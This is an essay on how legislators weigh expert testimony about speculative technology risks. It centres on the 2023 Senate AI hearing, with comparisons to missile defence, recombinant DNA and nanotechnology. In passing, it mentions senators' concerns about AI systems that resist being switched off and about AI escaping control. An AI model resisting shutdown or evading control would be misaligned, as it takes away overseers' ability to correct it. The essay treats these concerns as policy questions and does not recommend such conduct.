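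Decisions about technology have a political side, on which everyone affected has a claim, and a technical side, on which only relevant knowledge counts. Congressional hearings take testimony on both. A songwriter who objects that AI companies have copied her songs and a computer scientist who explains how a model reproduces them may both deserve to testify, the songwriter because she is affected and the scientist because of relevant knowledge.

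The theory sometimes calls for fewer people to judge a question. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel, and television viewers saw the flask survive. Other experts pointed out that the board had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and rails could have pierced the flask, but few viewers could have known that either mattered.

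Senators can judge some AI demonstrations for themselves. Blumenthal opened an earlier hearing with an AI imitation of his own voice, which was a fair test because anyone could hear the likeness. But if a witness showed senators a chatbot explaining how to make a pathogen, only a specialist could tell whether the instructions would work.

Collins and Evans also think the balance between the technical and political sides depends on the type of science. In *normal science*, specialists have no major disputes, and a witness can report the answer. In *Golem science*, they have not yet agreed but probably will, for example on whether a certain genetically modified potato damages rats' stomachs. *Historical science* deals with a single course of events that is too complicated to model accurately, such as the effect of modified crops on a whole ecosystem, so there is little point in waiting for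 agreement. In *reflexive historical science*, the outcome also depends on what people do in the meantime, as with global warming.

A speculative AI risk usually raises more than one type of question. Researchers can test whether a chatbot helps a beginner through a particular laboratory procedure and argue about the trial until they agree, so that question is Golem science. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a reflexive question, because the answer depends on laws, company decisions and rivalry between states. Russell made much the same point at the eighth AI Insight Forum when he declined to forecast doom the way one forecasts the weather.

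In reflexive cases, Collins and Evans count knowledge of politics, policy and regulation as technical. The September 2026 hearing had no China specialist, but on that view one would have been as much a technical witness as Painter was.

### Who decides what the question is?

Collins and Evans's theory is most useful once somebody has settled on a question and needs the right people to answer it. In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, argues that this leaves out the main reason for involving the public, which is to challenge how officials and experts have framed an issue. She considers adding knowledge a lesser reason.

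In *Seasick on the Third Wave* (2003), Wynne objected to how Collins and Evans used his own case. He thought they treated public issues as sets of factual statements for experts to judge true or false, when people often disagree about which facts matter and who gets to decide that. On this reading, the Cumbrian farmers were both supplying missing facts about sheep and rejecting the scientists' assumption that officials could predict and control what happened on the fells. Wynne (2008) was still complaining of "important misconceptions" in Collins and Evans's discussion of his work.

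The July 2023 hearing supports the critics, because the senators did not agree on what it was about. Blumenthal talked about engineered pandemics and systems that resist being switched off. Hawley's "true nightmare" was a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI and acted as governments unto themselves. He questioned Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, and about contractors in Kenya who had earned an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour for screening violent and sexual text for OpenAI. A virologist would have been a key witness on Blumenthal's subject but no help on Hawley's, and no expert could have told the senators which subject mattered more.

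In *King Canute meets the Beach Boys*, Collins and Evans (2003) replied to their critics and kept their distinction. They accepted that framing is political. But once there is a factual question, some people are better placed than others to answer it, and a government can't use a theory of framing to identify them. Collins and Evans had already acknowledged in 2002 that specialists may be working on questions that differ from the public's concerns.

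The reply is convincing for narrow questions, such as how much radioactive material a sheep takes up from grass. It is weaker when an answer looks purely technical but depends on how the question was framed. Amodei's biology warning was about knowledge that attackers lack and AI might supply. A specialist who thinks attackers mainly lack materials, practical skill or motive would have studied something else and might have reached a calmer or more worrying conclusion. Jasanoff and Wynne therefore give a committee a reason to ask each expert what the question takes for granted, and Collins and Evans give it a way to find people who can answer.

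Jasanoff suggests in *Technologies of Humility* that governments facing the unknown should consider framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. This approach is attractive for speculative risks because it doesn't require a forecast. A legislature can find out which hospitals would run short of beds in a pandemic without knowing how likely AI is to cause one.

### How an outsider can judge between experts

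Even when a question is clear, two people with the right experience may disagree about it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reasons to trust one of them over the other without becoming an expert. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether each eyewitness was at the scene and had good eyesight. Goldman finds five similar checks on intellectual experts. All five have problems, which grow worse when the subject is a speculative risk.

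A novice usually can't tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true or how well they support the conclusion. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman considers this a reasonable but inconclusive sign of greater expertise, and warns that well-coached speakers can imitate it.

Congressional hearings rarely give legislators the chance to notice whether a witness is an expert on the question being asked. In July 2023, senators questioned the panel in seven-minute rounds, and neither of the two professors on it challenged Dario Amodei's account of the biology in an opening statement. Amodei described Anthropic's study only in outline and offered senators private briefings, presumably because a detailed public account could help an attacker. A committee can fix the format by inviting a critic and letting witnesses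 question each other. Sending someone with a security clearance and a biology degree to the briefing would only partly solve the secrecy problem.

**Agreement among experts.** Numbers count only if the experts reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Let *H* be the claim, and let *X* and *Y* be two experts who both believe it. A novice who learns this should change the odds on *H* as follows:

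new odds = old odds × P(*X* believes *H* | *H* true) / P(*X* believes *H* | *H* false) × P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* does, *H* true) / P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* does, *H* false)

Suppose a senator thinks a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that each of two experts, *X* and *Y*, is three times as likely to believe the claim if it is true as if it is false. Learning that *X* believes it raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. If *Y* also believes it and judged the matter independently, the odds rise to 9 to 4, or about 69 per cent. If *Y* simply follows *X*, then given *X*'s view, *Y* is as likely to agree when the claim is false as when it is true, so the senator should stay at 43 per cent, even if a hundred such followers agree.

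Blumenthal made this mistake while chairing a hearing in July 2023. He told the panel that "a number of you" had put the worst biological dangers about two years away. Later he said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years off, and that all described it in terms of viruses and toxic chemicals. But in their opening statements, only Amodei reported any research on biology. Russell mentioned biological weapons once, in a list of grounds for recalling a system, and Bengio did not mention them. When Blumenthal asked about countermeasures, Bengio answered that the timeline was very uncertain and could be a few years or a couple of decades.

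Amodei noted that Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, had raised similar concerns with the Senate that March. This may have been independent support, but to judge that, senators would have needed to know whether Matheny had relied on evidence from the AI companies.

**Appraisal by other experts** includes degrees, prizes and appointments. Blumenthal introduced Bengio as one of the "godfathers of AI" and read out Russell's degrees and chairs. These credentials are good evidence of standing in AI, but they can't show standing in the study of AI catastrophe, because that field has no settled body of successes to certify.

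Collins and Evans argue that no certificate separates the few people who work on a question from the rest of their discipline. A committee does better to ask specialists in the field which of their colleagues have worked on the exact question. The specialists' answers are also a judgment of expertise, and a more precise one than a certificate.

A novice can often discover a witness's interests and biases, and these can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Hawley was looking for this kind of interest when he asked Amodei about a reported Google investment of $300 million for a stake of at least 10 per cent, which Amodei agreed sounded broadly correct. Bengio told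 the subcommittee that many academic researchers have no commercial ties and have reputations to protect.

Everybody knows which way money biases testimony about cancer drugs, but the direction is much harder to tell with AI risk. Amodei warned that products like his own could help people commit mass murder, and he asked for mandatory tests that he said might slow AI development substantially. That looks like testimony against interest. A sceptic could answer that alarm makes the product sound powerful, or suspect, as some guests at Schumer's eighth forum did, that companies want rules to keep out competitors. A senator who knows about Amodei's financial stake still doesn't know whether to adjust his estimate upward or downward.

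Academics can have interests at stake even without commercial ties. Goldman warns that a whole research field may exaggerate its findings to outsiders to win funding. Bengio asked for spending on safeguards to at least match spending on making AI more capable, which would benefit researchers in his own field, though this is no reason to think he was wrong.

Goldman thinks a person's track record may be a novice's best evidence of their expertise. Novices can sometimes judge a track record without already knowing the right answers, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to look up and check. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

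Nobody has a record of predicting human extinctions, so legislators can't use a witness's track record to judge expertise on the catastrophe itself. Track records are more useful for judging expertise on the steps that might lead to it. Amodei told the senators that in 2018, at OpenAI, he had been among the first researchers to document AI's smooth, rapid improvement, and that he had seen the trend hold many times since. Anyone can now compare that claim with what models have done. His biology forecast covered two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026, so tests of how much AI helps people with biological work can now help check it. A good record on AI progress is still weak evidence of skill in predicting attacks, particularly since people learn to forecast well mainly where they find out quickly whether they were right.

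Some philosophers doubt that these checks achieve much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves, but also rejects Goldman's alternative of judging the experts' reliability, arguing that this will not reliably lead novices to better-justified beliefs. Goldman admits that his method often leaves novices in a daunting position. But legislators have to vote even when they are unsure, and weak evidence about whom to trust is better than none. These doubts are a good reason to prefer laws that would still make sense if the expert behind them turned out to be wrong.

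### Amodei's warning, piece by piece

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that some parts of making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. He reported that Anthropic had spent six months with outside biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply this knowledge, and that the models of 2023 could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". He said a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that in two to three years "AI systems will be able to fill in all the missing pieces", unless somebody put safeguards in place.

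The extrapolation begins with how AI companies train models. Amodei told the subcommittee that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips, their speed and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He said the number of chips was multiplying by two to five each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates multiply the power of AI systems by about 6 to 20 each year, which comes to 32 times over two years at the low rate and 8,000 times over three years at the high rate.

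That is a very wide range, but even the low end is a great deal of growth, and Amodei's research makes him a strong witness on it. However, the figures measure what goes into a model. A witness needs other knowledge to say what a model with 32 times the input could do for someone trying to grow a virus.

Laboratory virologists are needed to explain which steps are hard and why. Some laboratory skills are tacit. People learn them by working beside someone who already has them and can't get them fully from written instructions. Collins and Evans regard such skills as something one person can pass, or fail to pass, to another. A chatbot could supply missing facts, but even a much more powerful one might fail to supply missing tacit skills, at least if it communicates only in text. Amodei's extrapolation assumes that progress on the steps AI could already help with would carry over to the remaining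 ones. Only people who have done the work can judge whether the remaining steps are of the same kind.

The warning also depends on how attackers behave. Amodei called the need for specialised knowledge "one of the things" that currently keeps people safe, which implies there are others. Few people may want to start a pandemic, and those who do may prefer simpler weapons, or police may catch them when they order materials. Specialists in terrorism, intelligence and past weapons programmes study these questions.

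Finally, someone has to turn all this into a probability. Amodei gave none, and one senator could take "substantial risk" to mean 5 per cent while another took it to mean 50. He also addressed only what AI systems will be able to do. Suppose, with invented figures, that models have a 50 per cent chance of gaining the ability and that, if they do, there is a 2 per cent chance of someone using it successfully within a few years. The chance of an attack by this route is then 1 per cent. A government should still go to great trouble to prevent a pandemic that has a 1 per cent chance of happening. But Amodei's field bears mainly on the 50 per cent, and the 2 per cent affects the result just as much.

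The table sorts the three witnesses by their careers and by what they told the subcommittee.

| Knowledge the warning needs | Amodei | Bengio | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training large models | Contributory | Contributory on the methods, referred on the largest models | Referred, from other work in AI |
| Laboratory virology | Referred, and perhaps interactional | None evident | None evident |
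| Behaviour of attackers | None evident | None evident | None evident |
| Probability judgement | A record on AI progress only | None evident | None evident |

Amodei's entry for virology is the most debatable. Before he moved into AI, he did a doctorate on neural circuits and then research at Stanford's medical school, although he left this out of his written testimony. That work gave him experience of biology but not of viruses, so it counts as referred expertise. He may have gained interactional expertise from six months of working with biosecurity specialists. Those specialists, whom his testimony does not name, provided the study's contributory expertise.

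Bengio helped to invent the methods behind today's models. But he told the senators that training one of the largest cost about a hundred million dollars, so most university researchers can't get direct experience of it. Russell had spent most of the previous decade studying how people can keep control of machines more powerful than themselves, and he described the inner workings of large language models as a mystery. He had also been an adjunct professor of neurological surgery. That field has little to do with how diseases could be made, though the title might reassure a senator worried about them.

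Witnesses also go outside their fields when they discuss policy. Bengio said that by his calculations the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". That estimate depends on whether companies follow the rules, agencies enforce them and other countries copy them. Bengio's work on neural networks does not cover these questions, and he did not explain the calculation in his answer. A senator might reasonably give this number very little weight while still giving a lot to his view of the danger.

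On biology, the industry witness, Amodei, had the larger say on this panel because he was the only one who reported a study. The two professors were independent of his company, but that independence is of limited value on a subject they had not worked on. Stanford HAI's categories would record the panel as one witness from industry and two from academia, and someone reading that count would probably conclude that independent scholars had the larger say on the danger.

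The labels also don't show what expertise was missing. A virologist from a university would have counted as "academia" and one from a vaccine maker as "industry", just as computer scientists would, though either could have told senators something that a third computer scientist could not. Bengio recognised the need for other expertise at the hearing, when he said that work on defences against rogue AI should bring AI researchers together with people who understand national security and biological and chemical weapons.

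Collins and Evans advise that the person responsible for such a combination must understand both fields well enough to translate between them. In July 2023 that person was Amodei, who also ran a company with a stake in the outcome. The subcommittee could also have called one of his biosecurity collaborators, who could have told senators whether the extrapolation seemed as straightforward from the laboratory side.

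Senators can also ask witnesses which parts of their answers come from their own work and who would know about the rest. Russell volunteered this when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, asked how musicians could protect their work from AI. He said he was not really an expert on copyright and suggested that his colleague Pamela Samuelson, who was, would make a great witness for a future hearing.

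## Did legislatures rely on the right experts in earlier disputes over uncertain technologies?

Russell could point senators to a better witness on copyright because it is an old field with known specialists. When a technology is new, people may not know which field understands its dangers. American legislators faced this problem with missile defence in 1969, gene splicing in the 1970s and nanotechnology in 2003. Enough time has passed since then to see, at least roughly, which knowledge mattered.

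### Missile defence: the fear and the witnesses

In September 1967 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced Sentinel, a network of radars and interceptor missiles meant to stop a small Chinese nuclear attack. Few people outside the government paid attention until the Army began acquiring land near Boston, Chicago and other cities, and residents found they would be living beside nuclear warheads. *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter of a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, quotes Daniel Fink, a senior Pentagon research official: "I just didn't foresee the outcry of the cities." In March 1969 President Nixon moved the sites away from the cities, renamed the system Safeguard and changed its main purpose to protecting US Minuteman nuclear missiles.

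The new fear was that by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union could destroy nearly all 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos before they were launched. This risk was speculative in the strict sense, because no two nuclear powers had ever exchanged missiles and analysts used assumptions in place of data. *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (Doty, 1972) points out that military analysts had learned their methods in the Second World War, when they had data on where bombs actually fell.

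The Senate Armed Services Committee called no opponents of missile defence in its 1968 hearings. The Foreign Relations Committee therefore set up a subcommittee under Albert Gore Sr. that heard several, including Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, and three men who had held top scientific posts under earlier presidents. These opponents argued that an attacker could easily get through the defence and that building it might start a new arms race.

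The Nixon administration answered that other scientists supported the Safeguard missile defense system. According to Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent*, senators asked who these scientists were, and Melvin Laird, the new defense secretary, sent a list of eight. Senator Gore invited four of them to testify. One declined, writing that "my opinions would be dangerously unqualified". The other three testified for Safeguard but did not try to rebut the technical objections. Two of them wanted it mainly as a step towards a much larger system, which Nixon had already rejected.

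Laird's deputy, David Packard, said he had talked to Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist with no connection to the Pentagon. Two days later Panofsky told the subcommittee that they had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He thought the decision to build Safeguard was unwise. In 1970 John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told senators that a panel including opponents of Safeguard had reported that the equipment would do the job. Two panel members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to Gore that the panel had not endorsed Foster's case, and Goldberger told the subcommittee that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning senseless from every direction. The panel's report, which the Pentagon later released, showed that the members thought a more cost-effective defence for Minuteman could be designed.

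Gore's subcommittee didn't need to understand radar to expose these claims. It only had to ask for names and invite the people named.

### Five per cent or twenty-five

The best-known quarrel of the debate was between Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician turned nuclear strategist, and George Rathjens, an MIT political scientist who had directed weapons evaluation for the Pentagon's advisers. Wohlstetter estimated that about 5 per cent of the Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack in the mid-1970s, while Rathjens estimated at least 25 per cent.

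According to Doty, anyone with high-school mathematics could do the calculation, and the answer depended on the assumptions. The Pentagon credited the Soviet Union with 420 of its large SS-9 missiles, each carrying three warheads, or 1,260 warheads for 1,000 silos. Wohlstetter assumed that a working warhead destroys its silo 95 per cent of the time. An illustrative calculation could also assume that one warhead in five fails on the way, though that figure is invented.

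If the attacker can see which warheads have failed and send others in their place, a tactic known as reprogramming, then about 1,008 working warheads cover every silo once. Some 50 Minutemen survive, or 5 per cent. Without reprogramming, the attacker has to choose all the targets in advance, so 740 silos get one warhead and 260 get two. A silo survives one warhead with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.24, and two with probability 0.24², or about 0.06. The number of survivors is then

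740 × 0.24 + 260 × 0.06 ≈ 193,

or 19 per cent. Lowering the 95 per cent to 87 brings it to 25. A senator choosing between the two experts was therefore really choosing between guesses about Soviet engineering.

Rathjens thought the number hardly mattered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971) reprints part of his Senate testimony, in which he agreed that Minuteman would become vulnerable sometime in the 1970s but objected that Safeguard would then provide "very, very little". It relied on a few large, fragile radars and a small stock of interceptors. If the Soviet Union built fewer missiles than the Pentagon feared, enough Minutemen would survive without a defence, and if it built somewhat more, it would overwhelm the defence. Safeguard would help only if the size of the Soviet force fell in a narrow range between the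 two.

Doty separated the Safeguard debate into the need for a defence, the adequacy of this one, and the political value of having it. Scientists who supported Safeguard talked mostly about need, and those who opposed it talked mostly about adequacy, so the two sides often did not contradict each other. The same can happen with AI, since a witness who proves that a danger is real has not shown that a particular bill would reduce it.

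In August 1969 the Senate upheld the Safeguard missile-defense system by 51 votes to 50, with Vice-President Spiro Agnew breaking the tie. Half the senators had sided with outside scientists against the president on a major weapon, which was extraordinary at the time, though some may have been thinking about cost or arms talks with Moscow rather than the scientists' technical objections.

The opponents were largely right that Safeguard would be inadequate. In 1970 the Pentagon admitted that the threat could outgrow what Safeguard was designed to handle, and it began work on the smaller, cheaper radars the critics had recommended. The Army declared its one completed site, in North Dakota, operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it. As for whether the system was needed, Rathjens was, if anything, too pessimistic about Minuteman. By the end of 1971, the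 Soviet Union had not carried out a confirmed test of the independently aimed warheads that both calculations assumed it would have.

### A professional society judges the witnesses

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), to which he belonged, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Operations research is the mathematical analysis of how complex systems perform. Rathjens refused to take part, as did two colleagues who had also opposed Safeguard, Jerome Wiesner and Steven Weinberg. In 1971 a six-man ORSA committee reported that the opponents' analyses were often "inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error".

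Some of the findings were fair. Rathjens conceded that he had wrongly accused Wohlstetter of assuming that the Soviet Union could replace every failed missile, when in fact Wohlstetter had assumed that it could not replace 15 per cent of them. Robert Kaiser, a member of the society who had read both the report and the Senate hearings, called the findings indisputable in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters to the society's journal. Another correspondent, Paul Gottfried, argued that scientists who rely on their professional reputations before Congress should expect their profession to check their work, because no one referees hearing transcripts.

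Doty objected that the committee had acted like a court without a court's safeguards, and five members of the society's council opposed publication for similar reasons. According to the Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971), Rathjens, Wiesner and Weinberg replied that much of the official data they had used was incorrect or incomplete. They also said that Howard Berger, a member of the committee, should have stood aside because he had once worked for Rathjens and then quit. Berger rejected the charge, according to a newspaper column reprinted in the Congressional Record's *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation* (1971).

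The decision to study only Minuteman's vulnerability was stranger. Wohlstetter had asked for that, and it left out the question of whether Safeguard would work, where the opponents had their best arguments. Doty reported that several senior scientific advisers who had taken no public side also thought the report avoided the main issue.

The committee also held the two sides to different standards of proof. It let Wohlstetter assume that the Soviet Union might learn to reprogram its missiles, and spent nine pages suggesting how it could do so. Panofsky, on the other side, doubted that Soviet submarines could keep the Minutemen trapped in their silos by exploding warheads overhead. The committee told him that he had to examine every reasonable version of the tactic and show that none could succeed. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government on strategic weapons and had taken no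 public part in the quarrel, thought this was backwards, because nobody had proposed even one workable version.

When a speculative risk can't be tested, the side that carries the burden of proof usually loses, and a committee can assign that burden without noticing. If a legislature asks AI companies to prove that no model could ever escape control, or asks critics to prove that one will, neither group can do it.

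Doty recorded that, among the people he knew with intimate knowledge of the subject, all but one of those who had supported missile defence liked the report, and all those who had opposed it disliked it. Several policymakers from other fields read it carefully and concluded that the criticised scientists had done poor work. Like Goldman's novice, they could follow a long list of small errors but could not see that the main question was missing. Donald Rumsfeld, then an adviser to Nixon, congratulated the society and predicted that experts would be more careful when testifying to Congress in future. Doty feared that fewer would be willing to testify at all.

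The society's president at the time, Robert Machol, still thought well of the Senate's debate in 1982, when he wrote in *The ORSA Guidelines Report* that it was the first time the public had seen the technological arguments about such a decision fully explored. However, one technology had received very little attention in the debate.

### The experts on software

A missile defence has to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and steer interceptors within minutes, and only a computer is fast enough. According to Slayton's *Arguments that Count* (2013), a history of American missile defence, the government's elite science advisers had no way to analyse the risks of computers, so they used physics to assess the radars and missiles instead. They could not analyse software with authority until decades later, after computing had become an established science.

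Computer professionals spoke up in the 1960s, but their arguments were easily dismissed as pessimism, Slayton said in a talk reported in Science Codex's *Who Speaks For Science?* By the 1980s they had mathematical models for analysing complex systems they had not built themselves, as well as higher standing in the Defense Department and seats on its panels.

David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, had one of those seats. In 1983 President Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a partly space-based defence against Soviet missiles. In May 1985 its managers invited Parnas to join a computing panel that paid $1,000 a day (Parnas, 1988, *SDI*). He resigned on 28 June and attached eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, on why nobody would be able to trust the software. The story made the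 front page of the New York Times. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reports that in December he told a congressional committee the software would be vulnerable to catastrophic failure.

His argument was mainly about testing. Engineers make large programs reliable by using them, finding the errors and correcting them. A defence against a full nuclear attack would have to work the first time, under conditions no one could reproduce beforehand.

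Parnas had given up well-paid work to say this, and Goldman's novice should notice such testimony against interest. The right field was finally being heard, but other people with similar expertise disagreed with him. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* reported that some panel members thought he had judged an undeveloped concept too hastily, since the panel existed to find problems and try to solve them. Another official panel, the Eastport Study Group (1986), concluded that the computing and the software were feasible.

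The United States never built Reagan's system, so events have not settled the argument. The best evidence comes from Patriot, a much simpler defence against shorter-range missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, Patriot had hit six targets on a test range before the Gulf War of 1991. Its designers had expected crews to run it for a few hours at a time, but in Saudi Arabia it ran for days, and a small timing error grew until one battery missed an Iraqi missile that killed 28 Americans in their barracks. The corrected software arrived the next day. The failure supports Parnas's view of how such software fails, though one bug in Patriot can't show that Reagan's system was impossible.

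Slayton's case also has limits. Webber admired the book in *The problem of missile defence* (2014) but thought it neglected the influence of money and lobbying. The neglect of software in 1969 did not necessarily lead anyone to the wrong conclusion, because the physicists who opposed Safeguard had enough reasons from radars and missile numbers alone. It did more damage to the senators who supported the system, who never had to answer whether its computers would work when needed.

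### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join a gene from one organism to the DNA of another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. They usually grew the result in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in everyone's intestines. People feared that a laboratory might accidentally make a new germ, perhaps one carrying genes from a tumour virus, and that a worker would carry it out in their body.

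The researchers themselves raised the alarm. In 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they voted to continue the ban on the most worrying experiments and pressed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, to set safety levels for the rest. They also asked for *biological containment*, the use of *E. coli* strains too disabled to survive outside a test tube.

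The scientists thought they had reassured the public, but newspapers ran frightening headlines. Two months later Edward Kennedy, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, held his first hearings on recombinant DNA research. A House subcommittee held hearings on 12 days between March and September 1977 (House Committee on Science and Technology, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research*, 1977). Kennedy and several members of the House sponsored bills to regulate the research.

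In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, asked for a pause on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments without waiting for Congress to act. The city manager appointed a review board of eight residents, none of whom worked in the field. They included a nurse, a physician, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. After about four months of listening to scientists on both sides, they agreed unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. They also recommended that the universities try to monitor whether the bacteria survived in laboratory workers' intestines.

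Judging the risk of recombinant DNA experiments with *E. coli* K12, the standard laboratory strain, called for expertise in gut bacteria. A group of specialists in that field met to discuss it in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. K12 had been grown in test tubes for decades, and it did not settle in the gut when researchers fed it to volunteers. Other researchers had given it genes that make related bacteria dangerous, but it still had not become a fully effective pathogen. The papers were published in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* as *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*.

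*Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, an essay published in The Harvard Crimson the same year, explains why such results should not have been surprising. Very few bacterial species can cause disease, because a germ needs several distinct abilities at once. New bacteria also have difficulty colonising a gut. Early in the twentieth century, the biologist Élie Metchnikoff tried to lengthen people's lives by replacing their gut bacteria with those in yogurt, but failed.

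Legislators came to accept this view. Kennedy stopped pressing his bill in the autumn of 1977, and none of the other bills became law. But scientific societies and universities had also been lobbying hard against legislation, so the bills might have failed even without Falmouth. By October, one of the scientists who had called for the original pause was writing that experts in infectious disease were virtually unanimous about K12. There was less agreement on other points, and some of those at Falmouth complained that the published summary gave too little weight to the chance that K12 might pass its new genes to hardier wild bacteria.

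On one view, the fear in this episode was exaggerated. Gut bacteriologists, a few of whom had been at Asilomar, already knew much of what calmed people in 1977 or could have found it out quickly. If the organisers had started by asking what makes a bacterium infectious, they might have spared biologists years of costly precautions and the public a scare.

The opposing view is that the precautions were reasonable given what people knew in 1974. Reassurance required experiments, and fear gave scientists a reason to do them. The precautions were also easy to undo, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within about two years of Falmouth.

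The accident record alone could not have settled the matter. By about 1978 scientists could point to more than 250 investigations without any sign of harm. But *n* safe trials show only that the rate of harm is probably below roughly 3/*n*, in this case 1.2 per cent per investigation, which would be an appalling rate for starting epidemics. Most of that work had also been done under the precautions in dispute. Scientists had a stronger reason for confidence once they understood why K12 could not do what people feared. Overall, the precautions look justified at the start, but harder to defend with each year they continued after that.

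### Nanotechnology

On 9 April 2003 the House Science Committee spent two hours on the social effects of nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre. It was considering a bill that would authorise up to $350 million for the National Science Foundation's work in the field, according to *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). The two fears were that tiny engineered particles might be poisonous and that people might one day build molecular machines that copied themselves out of control.

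House Science Committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) is the record of the hearing. Four witnesses testified:

- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur known for long-range forecasts
- Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a centre at Rice University studying how nanomaterials affect living things and the environment
- Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes *molecular manufacturing*, or building products atom by atom
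- Langdon Winner, a political theorist of technology at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute

Kurzweil (2003) made the most precise prediction. He said in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension, so most of it would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. The forecast held for computer chips, whose smallest parts have become very small, but not for buildings, cars and most other things people make.

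Peterson suggested in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) that the subject might be the hardest policymakers would face in the coming decades. Colvin's message was more modest and more useful: scientists had barely begun to study whether engineered nanoparticles were toxic. She could describe what her field had and had not measured, while Kurzweil and Peterson had to argue from trends and from what physics seemed to allow.

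Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman, tried to be fair to everybody. InternetNews' *House Panel Hears Nanotechnology Concerns* quotes him saying that nanotechnology would be neither the boon that technophiles predicted nor the disaster that technophobes feared. "The truth will be in between, and it is worth probing," he said. It was sensible to probe, but there was no evidence that the truth would be in between. If one witness says that a machine is impossible and another says that it will be catastrophic, the truth may well be at one end. A chair who assumes that it lies in the middle also lets anyone move the middle by making a more extreme claim.

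In the law it passed that December, Congress credited Colvin and others by providing for the research they wanted on health and environmental effects. It took no side on molecular manufacturing, but ordered a study of whether building things by molecular self-assembly was feasible. The National Research Council did the study and reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do.

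Winner (2003) wrote the day after the hearing that he had been the only witness to question whether nanotechnology deserved the money more than other national needs did. His main proposal was for panels of ordinary citizens to help assess the technology. A month later he told NetFuture, a newsletter he wrote for, that the fate of this "modest proposal" had surprised everybody, and the final law mentions citizens' panels. Congress adopted this suggestion from the most sceptical witness, but it ignored his question about spending priorities and authorised about $3.7 billion over four years.

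Toxicology has proved more relevant so far. Later experiments found, for example, that certain long carbon nanotubes inflamed the tissue of mice much as asbestos fibres do. Nobody has built a self-copying molecular machine of the kind people feared, but this is limited evidence because Peterson was talking about coming decades and only two have passed.

### What carries over to AI

In each dispute, some of the relevant knowledge came from outside the field that was building the technology. Physicists designed the radars and interceptors, but software engineers knew why the computers might fail. Specialists in gut bacteria knew whether the organisms that molecular biologists made by splicing genes could infect anyone. Making a new particle does not teach a chemist how it affects the lungs. Amodei's warning about biological weapons raised the same difficulty.

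The builders were still useful witnesses. Molecular biologists gave the first warning about recombinant DNA, and without them the bacteriologists might never have taken up the question. Builders are often the only people who know early on what a technology will soon be able to do, but they tend to misjudge how that ability leads to harm. In 1974 they overestimated the danger. Experts from outside the builders' field can therefore judge a danger to be smaller than the builders do, as well as larger.

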